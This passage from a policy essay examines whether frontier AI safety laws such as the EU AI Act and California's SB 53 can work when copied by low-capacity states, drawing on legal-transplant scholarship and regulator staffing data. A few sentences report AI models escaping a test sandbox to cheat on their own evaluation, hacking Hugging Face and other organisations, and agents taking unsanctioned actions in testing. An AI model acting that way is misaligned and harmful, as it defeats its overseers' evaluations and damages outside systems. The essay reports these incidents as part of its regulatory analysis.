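# Can frontier AI safety rules work when transplanted into low-capacity states?

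## What do frontier AI safety rules ask of a regulator?

Frontier AI safety rules are laws that require the companies building the most capable AI models to look for severe dangers in those models, reduce them, and tell the public or a government authority what they found. The laws address large-scale dangers: help with making biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and a developer losing control of its model. The European Union and California wrote the best-known of these laws, and lawmakers in New York, Illinois and South Korea have approved others. Elsewhere, governments whose regulators have few staff and little money are drafting similar AI laws, often using the EU's text as a template. It is unclear whether the borrowed rules will have any effect there.

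The staff and legal powers a regulator needs depend largely on what a rule requires it to do. If a law only requires a company to publish a safety plan, the state needs someone to notice when no plan appears. To judge whether the plan is any good, the state also needs engineers, a legal right to see the model, and probably a lawyer.

### Terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the state of the art. Legislators cannot measure "state of the art" directly, so they usually rely on the amount of computation used to train the model, counted as the total number of arithmetic operations. The wider term, *general-purpose AI (GPAI) model*, comes from the EU AI Act, which defines such a model by its generality, meaning that it can do many distinct tasks competently and other companies can build it into their own products (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose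 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). GPAI models include all frontier models and many far less capable ones.

The rules impose two kinds of duty. A *model-level duty* falls on the company that builds a model, such as a duty to test it for dangerous capabilities. An *application-level duty* applies to a particular use of AI and usually falls on whoever supplies or deploys the system. Suppose a bank in Nairobi screens loan applicants with software that runs on an American model. Whether the software treats applicants fairly is an application-level matter, which a Kenyan official can raise with the bank in person. But the official may also need to know whether the underlying model would help someone make a nerve agent. That is a model-level matter, and the people who know the answer are in San Francisco. In an example from Schwab and colleagues, a developer's choices about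 training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce sexual imagery of children, but the imagery can appear anywhere the model is used.

A *legal transplant* is a rule or institution that one legal system takes from another. The *Brussels effect* is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, and it has two forms. In the de jure form, another legislature copies EU law, which is a legal transplant. In the de facto form, nobody legislates, but companies follow the EU rule worldwide because running separate versions is not worth the trouble. A country can therefore get some benefit from a rule it never adopted, while adopting a rule does not guarantee any benefit.

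*Regulatory capacity* means the staff, skills, money, information, legal powers and independence a regulator has to do its job. A *low-capacity state* is one whose regulators lack most of what a given rule requires, so the label depends on the rule as much as on the state. A rich microstate with two officials responsible for all technology has low capacity to check frontier models. A much poorer country with a good banking supervisor may have plenty of capacity to police credit-scoring software.

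### The rules as of December 2026

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Every provider of a GPAI model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material, with some exceptions for open-source releases. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the model (including through adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the European Commission can designate other models.

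That leaves much open, including how much testing is enough and for which dangers. A Code of Practice fills in these details. According to *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025), an insider's account by a staff member at the EU's AI Office, thirteen scientists led the drafting over eleven months, and more than 1,000 participants commented. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all GPAI providers, and a third chapter, on safety and security, covers models with systemic risk. Under the third chapter, a company writes down in advance how much risk it will accept. It tests the model at fixed points in development, compares the results with its own limits, and decides whether to go ahead, add safeguards or stop. Around the time of release, it sends the AI Office a report on the model.

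Signing the Code is optional, but the Commission has told companies that have not signed to expect more requests for information and more detailed ones, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, but Meta had not as of May 2026.

The compute threshold is a crude way to decide which models to regulate. The Code's safety chapter was meant to cover five to fifteen providers, but Prović estimates that the 10^25 threshold already covered about 33 models in mid-2025. Each additional model above the threshold adds to the regulator's workload.

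California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that because the companies hold most of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the job of verifying it.

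The two laws require much the same things of companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds four duties in all of them: write a safety protocol, publish it (often with redactions), assess the model's risks, and mitigate them. The frameworks differ in scope. The American bills define "catastrophic" harms as those on the scale of 50 or more deaths or a billion dollars in damage, whereas the EU also counts infrastructure disruption, rights violations and large-scale manipulation.

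New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois lawmakers approved S.B. 315 in 2026, which goes further than either law in one respect by requiring an evaluation by an outside party. CSIS reports that drafts of the California and New York laws included the same requirement, but the final versions did not. The federal government opposes all of these state laws, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

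South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts both kinds of duty in one statute. It regulates "high-impact" applications such as those in healthcare and lending, and it requires risk assessment and risk management for systems whose training passed 10^26 operations, a threshold set by the implementing decree. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period before it imposes any fines.

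### The chain of tasks

These laws give the state a recurring set of jobs. No statute specifies the staff needed for each one, so the entries below are inferences from what the EU and Californian rules require. "On paper" means an official could do the job by reading and writing documents, without working directly with a model.

| Task | Staff | Technical access | Legal power | On paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
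| Identify who is covered | One analyst | None | Duty on developers to notify; power to demand compute records | Yes |
| Read a risk assessment | A few people with machine-learning training | None | Power to demand unredacted documents | Yes |
| Check an evaluation | Engineers and security specialists | The model, computing power, a sealed test environment | Power to compel access | No |
| Receive an incident report | Somebody on duty who can judge urgency | A secure channel | Reporting duty with a deadline | Yes |
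| Investigate | Lawyers, investigators, engineers | Logs, sometimes the model or its code | Power to demand records and question staff | Partly |
| Order a change | Engineers to specify it, lawyers to draft it | Enough to confirm the fix | Power to restrict or withdraw a model | The order, but not the confirmation |
| Fine | Lawyers and a litigation budget | None | Power to penalise, and assets within reach | Yes |

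Finding out which developers the rules cover is largely clerical work. The EU Act requires a provider to come forward within two weeks of crossing the threshold, so the regulator will hear from the honest ones. Public information can help it find the others. Schwab and four colleagues used published third-party estimates of training compute to check whether any developer outside the United States and China had crossed California's 10^26 threshold, and concluded that France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere had not. A single official could keep a list of covered developers this way. Near the threshold, though, an outside estimate may be too inaccurate to show whether a developer is covered, and the regulator can settle the question only with the developer's own records.

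Reading a risk assessment is also desk work, but it takes skill. The reader has to judge whether the tests measure the danger they are meant to, whether the company fixed its limits before it saw the results, and whether the safety margin is reasonable. Someone without training in machine learning can confirm little more than that the document has the right headings. Low-capacity states do benefit from California's publication requirement, since an official in Dhaka can download the same safety framework as an official in Sacramento. But the official in Dhaka can't get the redacted parts without some legal power over the company. The EU's AI Office has such power under Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets it demand technical documentation, model reports and other compliance material.

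A regulator can't check an evaluation from documents alone. Documents can show that a company tested its model for a capability, such as finding software vulnerabilities, and what score it reported. To learn whether the score is right, somebody has to rerun the test or run a better one. Article 92 lets the AI Office do this when documents prove insufficient or when its scientific panel raises an alert. The Office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Christoph adds that few people are qualified to evaluate a frontier model, and that there are fewer independent evaluators than there are people on the Office's own small staff.

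A regulator that wants to test frontier models has to be able to contain them, in addition to having the staff and the access. Schwab and colleagues cite a July 2026 disclosure by the UK AI Security Institute, one of the most experienced testing bodies in the world. Across ten evaluation runs, the institute recorded nineteen events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. If the institute struggles with containment, a new office in a small ministry should probably not attempt such tests.

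Under an outside audit requirement like Illinois's, the company pays an independent evaluator to do the technical work, and the regulator reads the report. The regulator still has to decide whether the evaluator was competent and truly independent, but that's a much smaller job than testing the model.

To receive incident reports, a regulator needs a form, a secure inbox and a person who can tell urgent reports from trivial ones. The AI Office has opened separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers inside AI companies, and for firms that build on another company's model. These channels cost little to set up, but making sense of the reports is harder. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and EU schemes, which found that neither has a way to combine related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold, and neither requires near misses to be reported.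 A regulator can therefore expect a short list of severe events, often without the smaller ones that would have shown a pattern.

A regulator investigating an AI incident usually needs more than documents, as events in July 2026 illustrate. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment to cheat on their own evaluation. They used a previously unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet, then hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that, days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. To reconstruct an event like this, an investigator needs logs, interviews with the engineers and somebody who can interpret both. The Commission can now require documents and interview company staff.

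Even so, the Hugging Face case may fall outside the Act, which generally exempts testing done before a model's release, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Because this gap is in the Act's text, more staff would not close it, and a country that copied the text would have the same gap.

A regulator needs to know a lot to order the right change, though the order itself takes little effort to write. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The same article also lets a company offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding and so close the matter. Judging a proposed remedy is easier than designing one, but the regulator still has to find out later whether the company kept its commitments.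 American legislators have mostly avoided such powers. A 2024 California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. CSIS finds no shutdown requirement in any of the newer state bills.

Imposing fines takes legal work, and the maximum fines vary enormously. The Commission can fine a GPAI provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. California's ceiling of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company of that size, and South Korea's is lower still. But a large maximum can make enforcement harder, because a company facing a €9 billion fine will spend freely on lawyers, and the regulator has to match them in court.

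How much of this work a country takes on depends on which law it copies. Under SB 53, the regulator has to identify companies, read what they publish, receive incident reports and occasionally go to court. That is mostly desk work, and it leaves open who does the verifying. The EU's chapter on general-purpose models requires all seven tasks.

### Who does this work now

The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, with over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, according to a reply from the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen to a member of the European Parliament, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. This is consistent with the commonly cited total of about 140, which Chowdhury and Das (2026) used in April 2026 in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*.

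However, far fewer than 140 people work on enforcement. Of the units the European Commission lists, only two supervise AI companies, one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety. The others include units for robotics, for health and life science, and for "AI for Societal Good". According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the two supervisory units had 71 people when enforcement began in August 2026, with about 40 more posts to come during 2027. The safety unit, which handles the frontier models, had 36 people in July according to Stan, and about 40 in the autumn according to Uuk's summary. A panel of 60 outside scientists supports the two units. Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

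The AI Office, the best-resourced frontier regulator in the world, has about 70 enforcement staff, and about 40 of them work on the most dangerous models. They began with the tasks that can be done on paper. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Office's enforcement powers took effect, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55.

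By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute can test models, and has hired from leading technology companies and research institutions to do so, but it has no enforcement power. Prović describes it as a technical partner to industry. According to Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the institute began with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, and at least two of the Office's staff had moved to the institute that year. These figures are starting sums rather than current annual budgets, but they show the order of magnitude of funding that serious model testing has required.

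California created no new regulator for SB 53. It assigned incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes, and enforcement to the Attorney General. The total headcount of either body is therefore a poor guide to how many people read AI reports. The author notes in the Carnegie report suggest that these agencies and AI companies recruit from the same pool of people. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has gone to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI. If California has to bid against the companies it oversees, a ministry on a civil-service pay scale in a poorer country will find hiring even harder.

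### The EU's own delays

Chowdhury and Das also write that only eight of the EU's 27 member states had formally designated national enforcement bodies, although the deadline was August 2025. This figure needs more correction, because it probably comes from the Commission's list of national contact points, which counts notified contact points rather than designated authorities. The list had eight entries in March 2026, as Marcelin (2026) reported in *Enforcement of the AI Act* for the European Parliament's research service. On the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page, three of the eight entries, those for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, carried a note that the national decision was still pending. Denmark and Finland did not appear, although they already had laws in force naming their authorities.

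A better count comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act country by country. Each member state needs two kinds of authority, one to police AI systems on the market and one to oversee the bodies that certify them. As of 17 June 2026, nine states had designated both, twelve, including Germany and France, were partway there, and six had designated neither. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a mapping from September, suggests much more progress, with 72 bodies across the EU and three neighbouring countries. But its governance models for Austria and Belgium are built around agencies that neither country had formally appointed as of June, so it may be counting some planned bodies as existing ones.

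The Commission alone, not these national bodies, enforces the frontier rules. The delay is in the application-level part of the Act, and it goes beyond appointments. The technical standards that companies need to prove compliance missed their deadline. The EU then postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. A few dozen specialists in a single office are running the model-level chapter, although it sounds like the more demanding one. This pattern is awkward for countries thinking of copying the Act, because the application-level rules need an authority in every member state, and even well-funded European governments have been late in providing them.

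### A small regulator for comparison

Bangladesh published a national AI policy in early 2026. Chowdhury and Das report that it proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk AI systems, and an oversight committee with quasi-judicial powers. They expect one of the planned institutions, the National Data Governance Authority, to start with about a dozen officials on loan from the government's technology division, most of them with no background in machine learning. This is a forecast, but they spent a decade in the country's civil service and have seen how new agencies there find their first staff.

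Rwanda's national AI policy, approved in April 2023, was estimated to cost $76.5 million over five years. As of 2023 the government had raised $1.2 million, less than 2 percent of that. The budget covers the whole policy, including services and skills, so only part of the money would be available for supervision. The Responsible AI Office that was supposed to run the policy had not opened by April 2026.

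The comparison with Brussels is rough, since the Bangladeshi authority would be a data regulator with no specific mandate for frontier models. It would have a dozen officials, against about 40 in the AI Office's safety unit, but the gap in expertise and legal power is larger than the gap in headcount. Most of the European unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and they have a legal right to inspect models, backed by fines in the billions. The workload hardly shrinks with the size of the country, because a frontier model is just as complicated in Dhaka as in Brussels and its safety report takes just as long to read.

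## What does research on borrowed law predict?

More staff might not be enough to make a borrowed AI rule work. Legal scholars have argued for over fifty years about what happens when one country borrows another's rule, and some of the failures they describe happened in rich countries with excellent courts. They studied commercial codes, labour law and constitutions, so any implications for frontier AI are drawn by analogy.

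### Does a rule survive the move?

The legal historian Alan Watson thought borrowing was the normal way for law to change. In *Legal Transplants* (1974), he argued that lawmakers take most of a society's laws from elsewhere rather than developing them from its own experience, so most law operates in a society very different from the one that produced it. He called this "not a matter for great concern", in a passage that Gerkens highlights in *50 Years of Alan Watson's Legal Transplants*. Watson's later chapter, also titled *Legal Transplants*, says lawmakers copy because it spares them the effort of thinking, though copying may not serve the public or even the ruling elite. On this view, a ministry that starts from the EU AI Act is doing what lawmakers have nearly always done. But Watson's evidence was mostly about how rules spread, not whether people obey them afterwards.

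In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974), the labour law expert Otto Kahn-Freund considered when lawmakers can safely borrow foreign laws. He compared moving a carburettor from one car to another, where a mechanic can expect it to run, with transplanting a kidney, which the new body may reject. Legal rules fall somewhere between the two. International limits on a shipowner's liability are close to the carburettor.

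Two centuries earlier, Montesquieu had argued that laws depend so heavily on climate, religion, wealth and custom that one nation's laws would suit another only by great coincidence. Kahn-Freund thought that industry, cities and mass media had weakened most of those obstacles, at least between developed countries, and that politics now mattered most. He advised lawmakers to ask whether a foreign rule existed because of a distribution of power that their own country didn't share, for instance between courts and ministers, or between employers and unions.

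His main example was Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971, which took many of its rules from the United States. American unions and employers usually wrote a formal agreement for a single plant, in language that a court could interpret. British bargaining was almost continuous and much of it relied on unwritten custom, so it made little sense to treat the results as contracts. The Act's system of union registration may have owed something to Australia, where a union had to register to take full part in arbitration. Britain rejected compulsory arbitration, so unions there gained much less by registering. Parliament repealed the Act in 1974. The transplant failed even though Britain had plenty of regulatory capacity.

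The EU's Code of Practice for AI developers depends on a similar support, because companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information. A state that offers its own voluntary code but can't make such requests has copied the code without that support.

Politics also shaped the AI Act. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and protecting fundamental rights isn't a sufficient basis by itself. Almada and Radu (2024) explain in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that EU lawmakers therefore relied on their power over the single market and built the Act on product-safety law. Almada and Radu think this form protects rights poorly, since many harms to rights are hard to express as a probability multiplied by a severity. A sovereign state that copies the Act's structure takes on these drawbacks even though it doesn't face the EU's constitutional limits.

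Pierre Legrand's *The Impossibility of ‘Legal Transplants’* (1997) argues that a rule can't be moved between legal cultures, because it consists of words and the meaning a culture gives them, and only the words can travel. In a sentence quoted in Teubner's *Legal Irritants* (1998), Legrand writes that a rule's meaning "does not survive the journey from one legal culture to another". The EU's phrase "systemic risk" seems likely to have this problem. People who helped draft the Code know roughly what the phrase requires, but an official elsewhere who has only the statute knows much less.

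Watson and Legrand's disagreement was partly about the meaning of "transplant". Watson accepted that a borrowed rule wouldn't work exactly as it had at home, and thought Legrand was using the word in a different sense. Transplants are very common if the word refers only to a rule's text, but they may be rare if it also includes the rule's original effect.

Teubner objects that Legrand can't account for the many legal transfers that have gone smoothly, but he also thinks Watson pays too little attention to pressures from outside the legal profession. His test case is "good faith", a principle of continental contract law that an EU consumer directive brought into British law in 1994. British judges had earlier called it "unworkable in practice". Teubner predicted that lawyers would have to rework both the principle and the British rules around it, so British law would neither reject it nor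 simply absorb it. The result would differ from the original because British and continental businesses operate differently. He calls such a rule a *legal irritant*. By analogy, a copied duty to assess frontier risks might turn into something its drafters never planned, such as a licence that local start-ups have to buy or an ongoing reason for a ministry to talk to OpenAI.

### The transplant effect

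Graziadei observes in a survey of this debate that most of it was theoretical and had little connection with actual law reform projects. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) tried to measure the results of borrowing in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*. Other economists had argued that a country's legal family mattered most, and that English common law protected investors best. Berkowitz and colleagues suspected that how a country received its law mattered more, and tested this on the same 49 non-socialist countries those economists had studied.

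They classed ten countries as "origins", which had developed their legal systems largely by themselves: Austria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other 39 were transplants. They classed a transplant as "receptive" if, when it first received a comprehensive modern legal system, usually in the nineteenth century, it adapted the law to local conditions or its population was already familiar with the law's basic principles. Eleven countries qualified, and the remaining 28, including Kenya, Nigeria and India, were "unreceptive".

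Japan counted as receptive because it had adapted the law it borrowed. Its drafters worked from French models, switched mainly to German ones, and left room for local custom. Australia, Canada and New Zealand counted because British settlers had brought English law with them. Colombia met neither condition. It copied a Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly but dropped the requirement that the state approve new corporations, apparently without considering the effect on business. Later in the century it copied Chilean law and added the requirement, after most other countries had relaxed it.

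The outcome was "legality", meaning how effective a country's legal institutions were in 1980–95. The authors combined five survey ratings, each on a scale from zero to ten:

Legality = 0.381 × judicial efficiency + 0.578 × rule of law + 0.503 × absence of corruption + 0.347 × low risk of expropriation + 0.384 × low risk of contract repudiation

The weights come from principal components analysis, which combines overlapping measures into one index while keeping as much of their variation as possible. Scores ranged from 8.5 to 21.9 and averaged about 16.

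The main regression predicts a legality score of 16.7 for a country outside the OECD (the club of mostly rich democracies) that has English, German or Scandinavian law and isn't an unreceptive transplant. The predicted score is 3.0 points lower for an unreceptive transplant, 2.1 lower for a country with French law, and 4.3 higher for an OECD member. Kenya, an unreceptive transplant with English law, therefore has a predicted score of 13.7, against 16.7 if it had been receptive. These variables account for about 74 percent of the variation in legality. There was no statistical difference in legality between receptive transplants and the countries where the legal systems originated.

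The laws on paper barely differed between the origin countries and the unreceptive transplants, even though their institutions performed very differently. On an index of shareholder protection, the origins averaged 3.0 and the unreceptive transplants 2.9. The unreceptive transplants scored slightly higher on creditor protection, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Berkowitz and colleagues explain the gap through demand. If people understand a law and find it useful, they use it, and then they want courts and lawyers who can apply it well. Otherwise, the law goes unused and nobody pushes to improve it. The estimated effect on national income comes entirely through legality. In the model, Colombia's income per head in 1994 would have been about $3,785 instead of $1,400 if its transplant had been receptive.

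The main result held up when the authors recoded several doubtful cases and when they used a different set of ratings from 1997–98. But a regression on 49 countries is a weak basis for a forecast. British settlers brought money, schools and trade links as well as law, and it's hard to separate the effect of familiarity with the law from the effects of the rest. The study had no data on how well each country's institutions had worked before the transplant. OECD membership also overlaps heavily with the coding, since only four of the 28 unreceptive transplants were members. A weak legal system may have kept some countries out.

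The study also compares whole legal systems, whereas an AI law is one statute. A country's early history evidently doesn't permanently determine how well borrowed law works there. Singapore and South Korea are both in the unreceptive group, and South Korea now has its own frontier AI rules.

A follow-up study, *Evolution of Corporate Law and the Transplant Effect* (Pistor, Keinan and colleagues, 2003), compared how company law changed over time in six countries. It found that transplanted law often stagnates for long periods and then changes radically or even erratically, and that foreign models remain dominant for years after the first transplant. Stagnation would probably do more damage in frontier AI than in company law, because training runs keep growing. If a country copied the EU's compute threshold and never updated it, its rules would fall further behind each year.

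### Why governments copy

A government's reasons for borrowing a law affect what it does with the law later. In *A Typology of Legal Transplants* (2003), the American law professor Jonathan Miller used examples from Argentina to sort transplants by motive, though the motives often overlap. Some lawmakers copy a law to avoid working out their own solution, as Watson described. Others copy because a foreign government, lender or company has made the rule a condition of doing business. Some want the prestige of the foreign model. Argentina's 1853 constitution drew on that of the United States, whose admirers could cite American success as a reason to follow it. In other cases, local people or groups, whom Miller calls entrepreneurs, have put effort into learning a foreign model and stand to gain if their country adopts it.

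Drafters who copy to save effort are unlikely to examine what they copy, so mistakes like Colombia's can slip in. A government that adopts a rule under outside pressure has a reason to apply it only while the pressure lasts, and only where the outsider can see. Prestige may support a rule for longer if the public and the courts also care about the foreign model. Rules brought in by entrepreneurs seem the most likely to be used later, because somebody in the country knows how the rule is supposed to work and wants it to. Spamann found that most of the people who wrote the legal treatises and reform projects he studied had trained in the core countries of their legal family. A Kenyan lawyer who comes home after two years at the AI Office might do more to make a borrowed frontier rule work than the rule's wording does.

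*Building State Capability* (2017), by the development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, gives a less hopeful account of what happens when only appearances matter. It describes *isomorphic mimicry*, in which an organisation adopts the outward form of a successful one without its function. The idea comes partly from biology, where some harmless snakes have the colouring of venomous ones, so predators leave them alone.

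Governments get rewards for the form of their institutions because form is easy to see. A donor in Washington can check in an afternoon whether a country has an AI law, a strategy and an authority with a website. Finding out whether the authority has ever changed a company's behaviour would take months in the country. Ministers can pass a law within a single term but will probably have left office before a new regulator becomes competent. For officials, following an approved template is also safer than trying a local solution that might fail and be hard to defend.

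Their other concept, *premature load bearing*, concerns the damage a task can do to an organisation too weak to perform it. Suppose a new AI authority has to review risk assessments from the world's largest technology companies. Its officials can't do this properly, so they approve files unread or invent exceptions. Soon everyone knows that the real procedure differs from the official one, and the authority finds it harder to enforce even the simple rules it could have handled. An unused rule does little harm by itself, but on this argument an overambitious one can leave a regulator weaker than before.

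### Conditions for a working transplant

Together, these theories suggest four things to look for before expecting a borrowed rule to work. Nobody has tested the four as a set or shown how far strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

| Condition | What an observer could check | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Local demand | People or firms in the country complain under the rule, ask for the information it produces, or cite it in court | Berkowitz and colleagues; Miller |
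| Adaptation | The drafters considered alternatives and can explain from local facts what they kept and what they changed | Berkowitz and colleagues |
| Fit with existing institutions | The courts, standards and companion rules that the text relies on exist, and the body that receives a power has the political standing to use it | Kahn-Freund |
| A regulator able to do the task | Its own officials have completed the task to a standard that an outside expert would accept | Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock |

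For Berkowitz and colleagues, a country that adopts a foreign text word for word can still count as having adapted it, provided it made an informed choice after studying the alternatives. Crum expects something similar to happen with AI. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), Crum doubts that the EU will set a single global standard and describes regulators who watch one another and copy selectively, depending on how similar they judge their circumstances to be.

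If a state with a dozen AI officials copied the EU's rules on assessing systemic risk, those officials would have to review what the developers send in.

Local demand for these rules looks weak. The Nairobi bank with the loan-screening software has no special interest in whether the underlying model could help someone make a nerve agent. Everyone in the country would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, but no one in particular has a reason to press the regulator about it. The most likely users of the rules are a national cybersecurity agency, which might want early warning of new hacking capabilities, and local software firms, which might want technical documentation. Sensible drafters would talk to them first.

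Adapting a law takes little effort if the drafters understand what they are copying. The EU's threshold would cover dozens of models, and a dozen officials can't read that many risk assessments properly. A state could raise the threshold or limit the duty to models with many local users. Copying the EU's figure just because it is in the text would be closer to what Colombia did.

Fitting the rules to the borrowing country is harder. Crum finds the AI Act highly procedural and open-ended, so a state that copies the statute without the Code gets only the vague part. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a political as well as a technical decision. Kahn-Freund made the same point about union recognition. In American labour law, a regulatory commission decided which union an employer had to recognise. Britain's 1971 Act gave that decision to a court, and he objected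 that in a parliamentary system the government should answer to Parliament for it. A country that borrows the risk review has to settle who is accountable for a wrong decision.

A regulator staffed by a dozen generalists could do little more than check the headings, yet its record of completed reviews would look much like the AI Office's. In most low-capacity states, the duty would probably fail the conditions of demand and regulator ability. Whether it meets the other two depends on how carefully the government drafts its law.

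The theories predict different outcomes. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock would expect the authority to lose credibility but the empty reviews to continue, because they satisfy the people watching from abroad. Teubner would expect the duty to turn into something else. Berkowitz and colleagues would expect companies and citizens to stop turning to the authority, and demand to fall further. An observer who came back after five years could tell these outcomes apart by looking at what the officials did with the assessments.

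### Do technical rules travel better?

Frontier rules are highly technical, which may make them easier to transplant. Kahn-Freund thought obstacles to borrowing were weakest in trade and transport, and strongest in matters close to people's lives, such as the family and criminal law. No local custom conflicts with a rule that a developer must report what its model can do, and a threshold of 10^26 operations means the same thing in Seoul as in Sacramento.

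*The Viability of Transplanted Law* (1997), a study of a foreign investment code that Kazakhstan had imported, provides some evidence for this view. Kazakhstan accepted the code even though it neither came from Kazakh culture nor suited it. But the case also fits the demand condition, since foreign investors had an obvious use for such a code.

A technical rule can still fail for other reasons. In the 1930s Britain refused to join the Geneva Conventions on bills of exchange and cheques, a subject with very little connection to national culture. Kahn-Freund blamed the legal profession, which was proud of its own code of 1882 and attached to the doctrine that nobody can validate a forgery. Shipping law can also be enforced without officials, because an owner whose cargo is ruined will sue the shipping company. Frontier AI rules lack this advantage, because a developer's careless risk assessment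 does not in itself cause anyone a loss to sue over.

Technical content makes a rule's wording easier to transplant by removing cultural obstacles, but it also makes the regulator's review harder. It therefore helps most with duties that a company can carry out alone, such as submitting a document.

For technical rules, two pieces of advice also conflict. The transplant effect study favours a deliberate local choice, which may mean changing the text. But a developer that operates worldwide would rather have the same text everywhere, because it can then send every government the same report, and it's more likely to comply if compliance costs almost nothing. Kahn-Freund likewise found few obstacles where countries borrowed to make their laws uniform. A state with little power over the developer might do better to copy closely the part of the rule that the developer has to follow.

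The International Labour Organization dealt with a similar tension by making some rules strict and others flexible. Its conventions set out the freedom to join a union in strict legal terms, but require only "measures appropriate to national conditions" for collective bargaining. Frontier AI rules could likewise use identical wording everywhere for what a company must submit, while letting each country decide who reads the submissions and what to do with them.

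## Which AI rules have low-capacity states copied so far?

Low-capacity states have mostly copied the EU AI Act's rules on risky uses of AI and left out its rules on the most capable models. Several of their best-known texts are still bills. The evidence is fairly direct because researchers have read the texts themselves, but it includes little about how companies responded.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

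The most detailed count comes from Schwab and colleagues, who in June and July 2026 reviewed the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions where nobody builds frontier models. They covered the EU, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa; Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru; Israel and the United Arab Emirates; and India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia.

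Most of these countries are not low-capacity states, though Kenya and Nigeria come closest. Kenya has the lowest score (3.42) and France the highest (8.15) on the researchers' own composite index, which combines economic weight, computing infrastructure, diplomacy and other measures. The researchers chose the sample partly for regional spread and the languages they could read, and they warn against generalising from it.

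The team looked for rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models or systems, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Each relevant section of a document usually became one record. If a full search of a country's texts found nothing in an area, the team recorded that too. A language model proposed most entries, a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for every country.

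The search found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85, or 22 percent, are in binding law that is in force. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together more than half. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own, including France and Germany, where EU law applies directly.

Of 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, six are binding, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act. (The paper's abstract lists only the EU as imposing such a duty, which contradicts the count in its main text.) Most of the other 130 are guidance, strategies or unpassed bills. Ninety of the 136 let organisations assess themselves. Outside the EU, no company that provides a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model has a binding duty to report serious incidents.

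These numbers partly reflect document length, since a long document with many sections produces more records than a short one with a single strong duty. The researchers also built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. A document's legal form can also be a poor guide to its effect. A Japanese expert told the team that companies there read ministry guidance as an order.

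A shortage of skilled officials can't be the only reason countries leave out the model-level rules. Canada, Japan and the UK all have institutes that can evaluate AI models, but none legally requires developers to have their models tested.

### The wider picture from the Global Index

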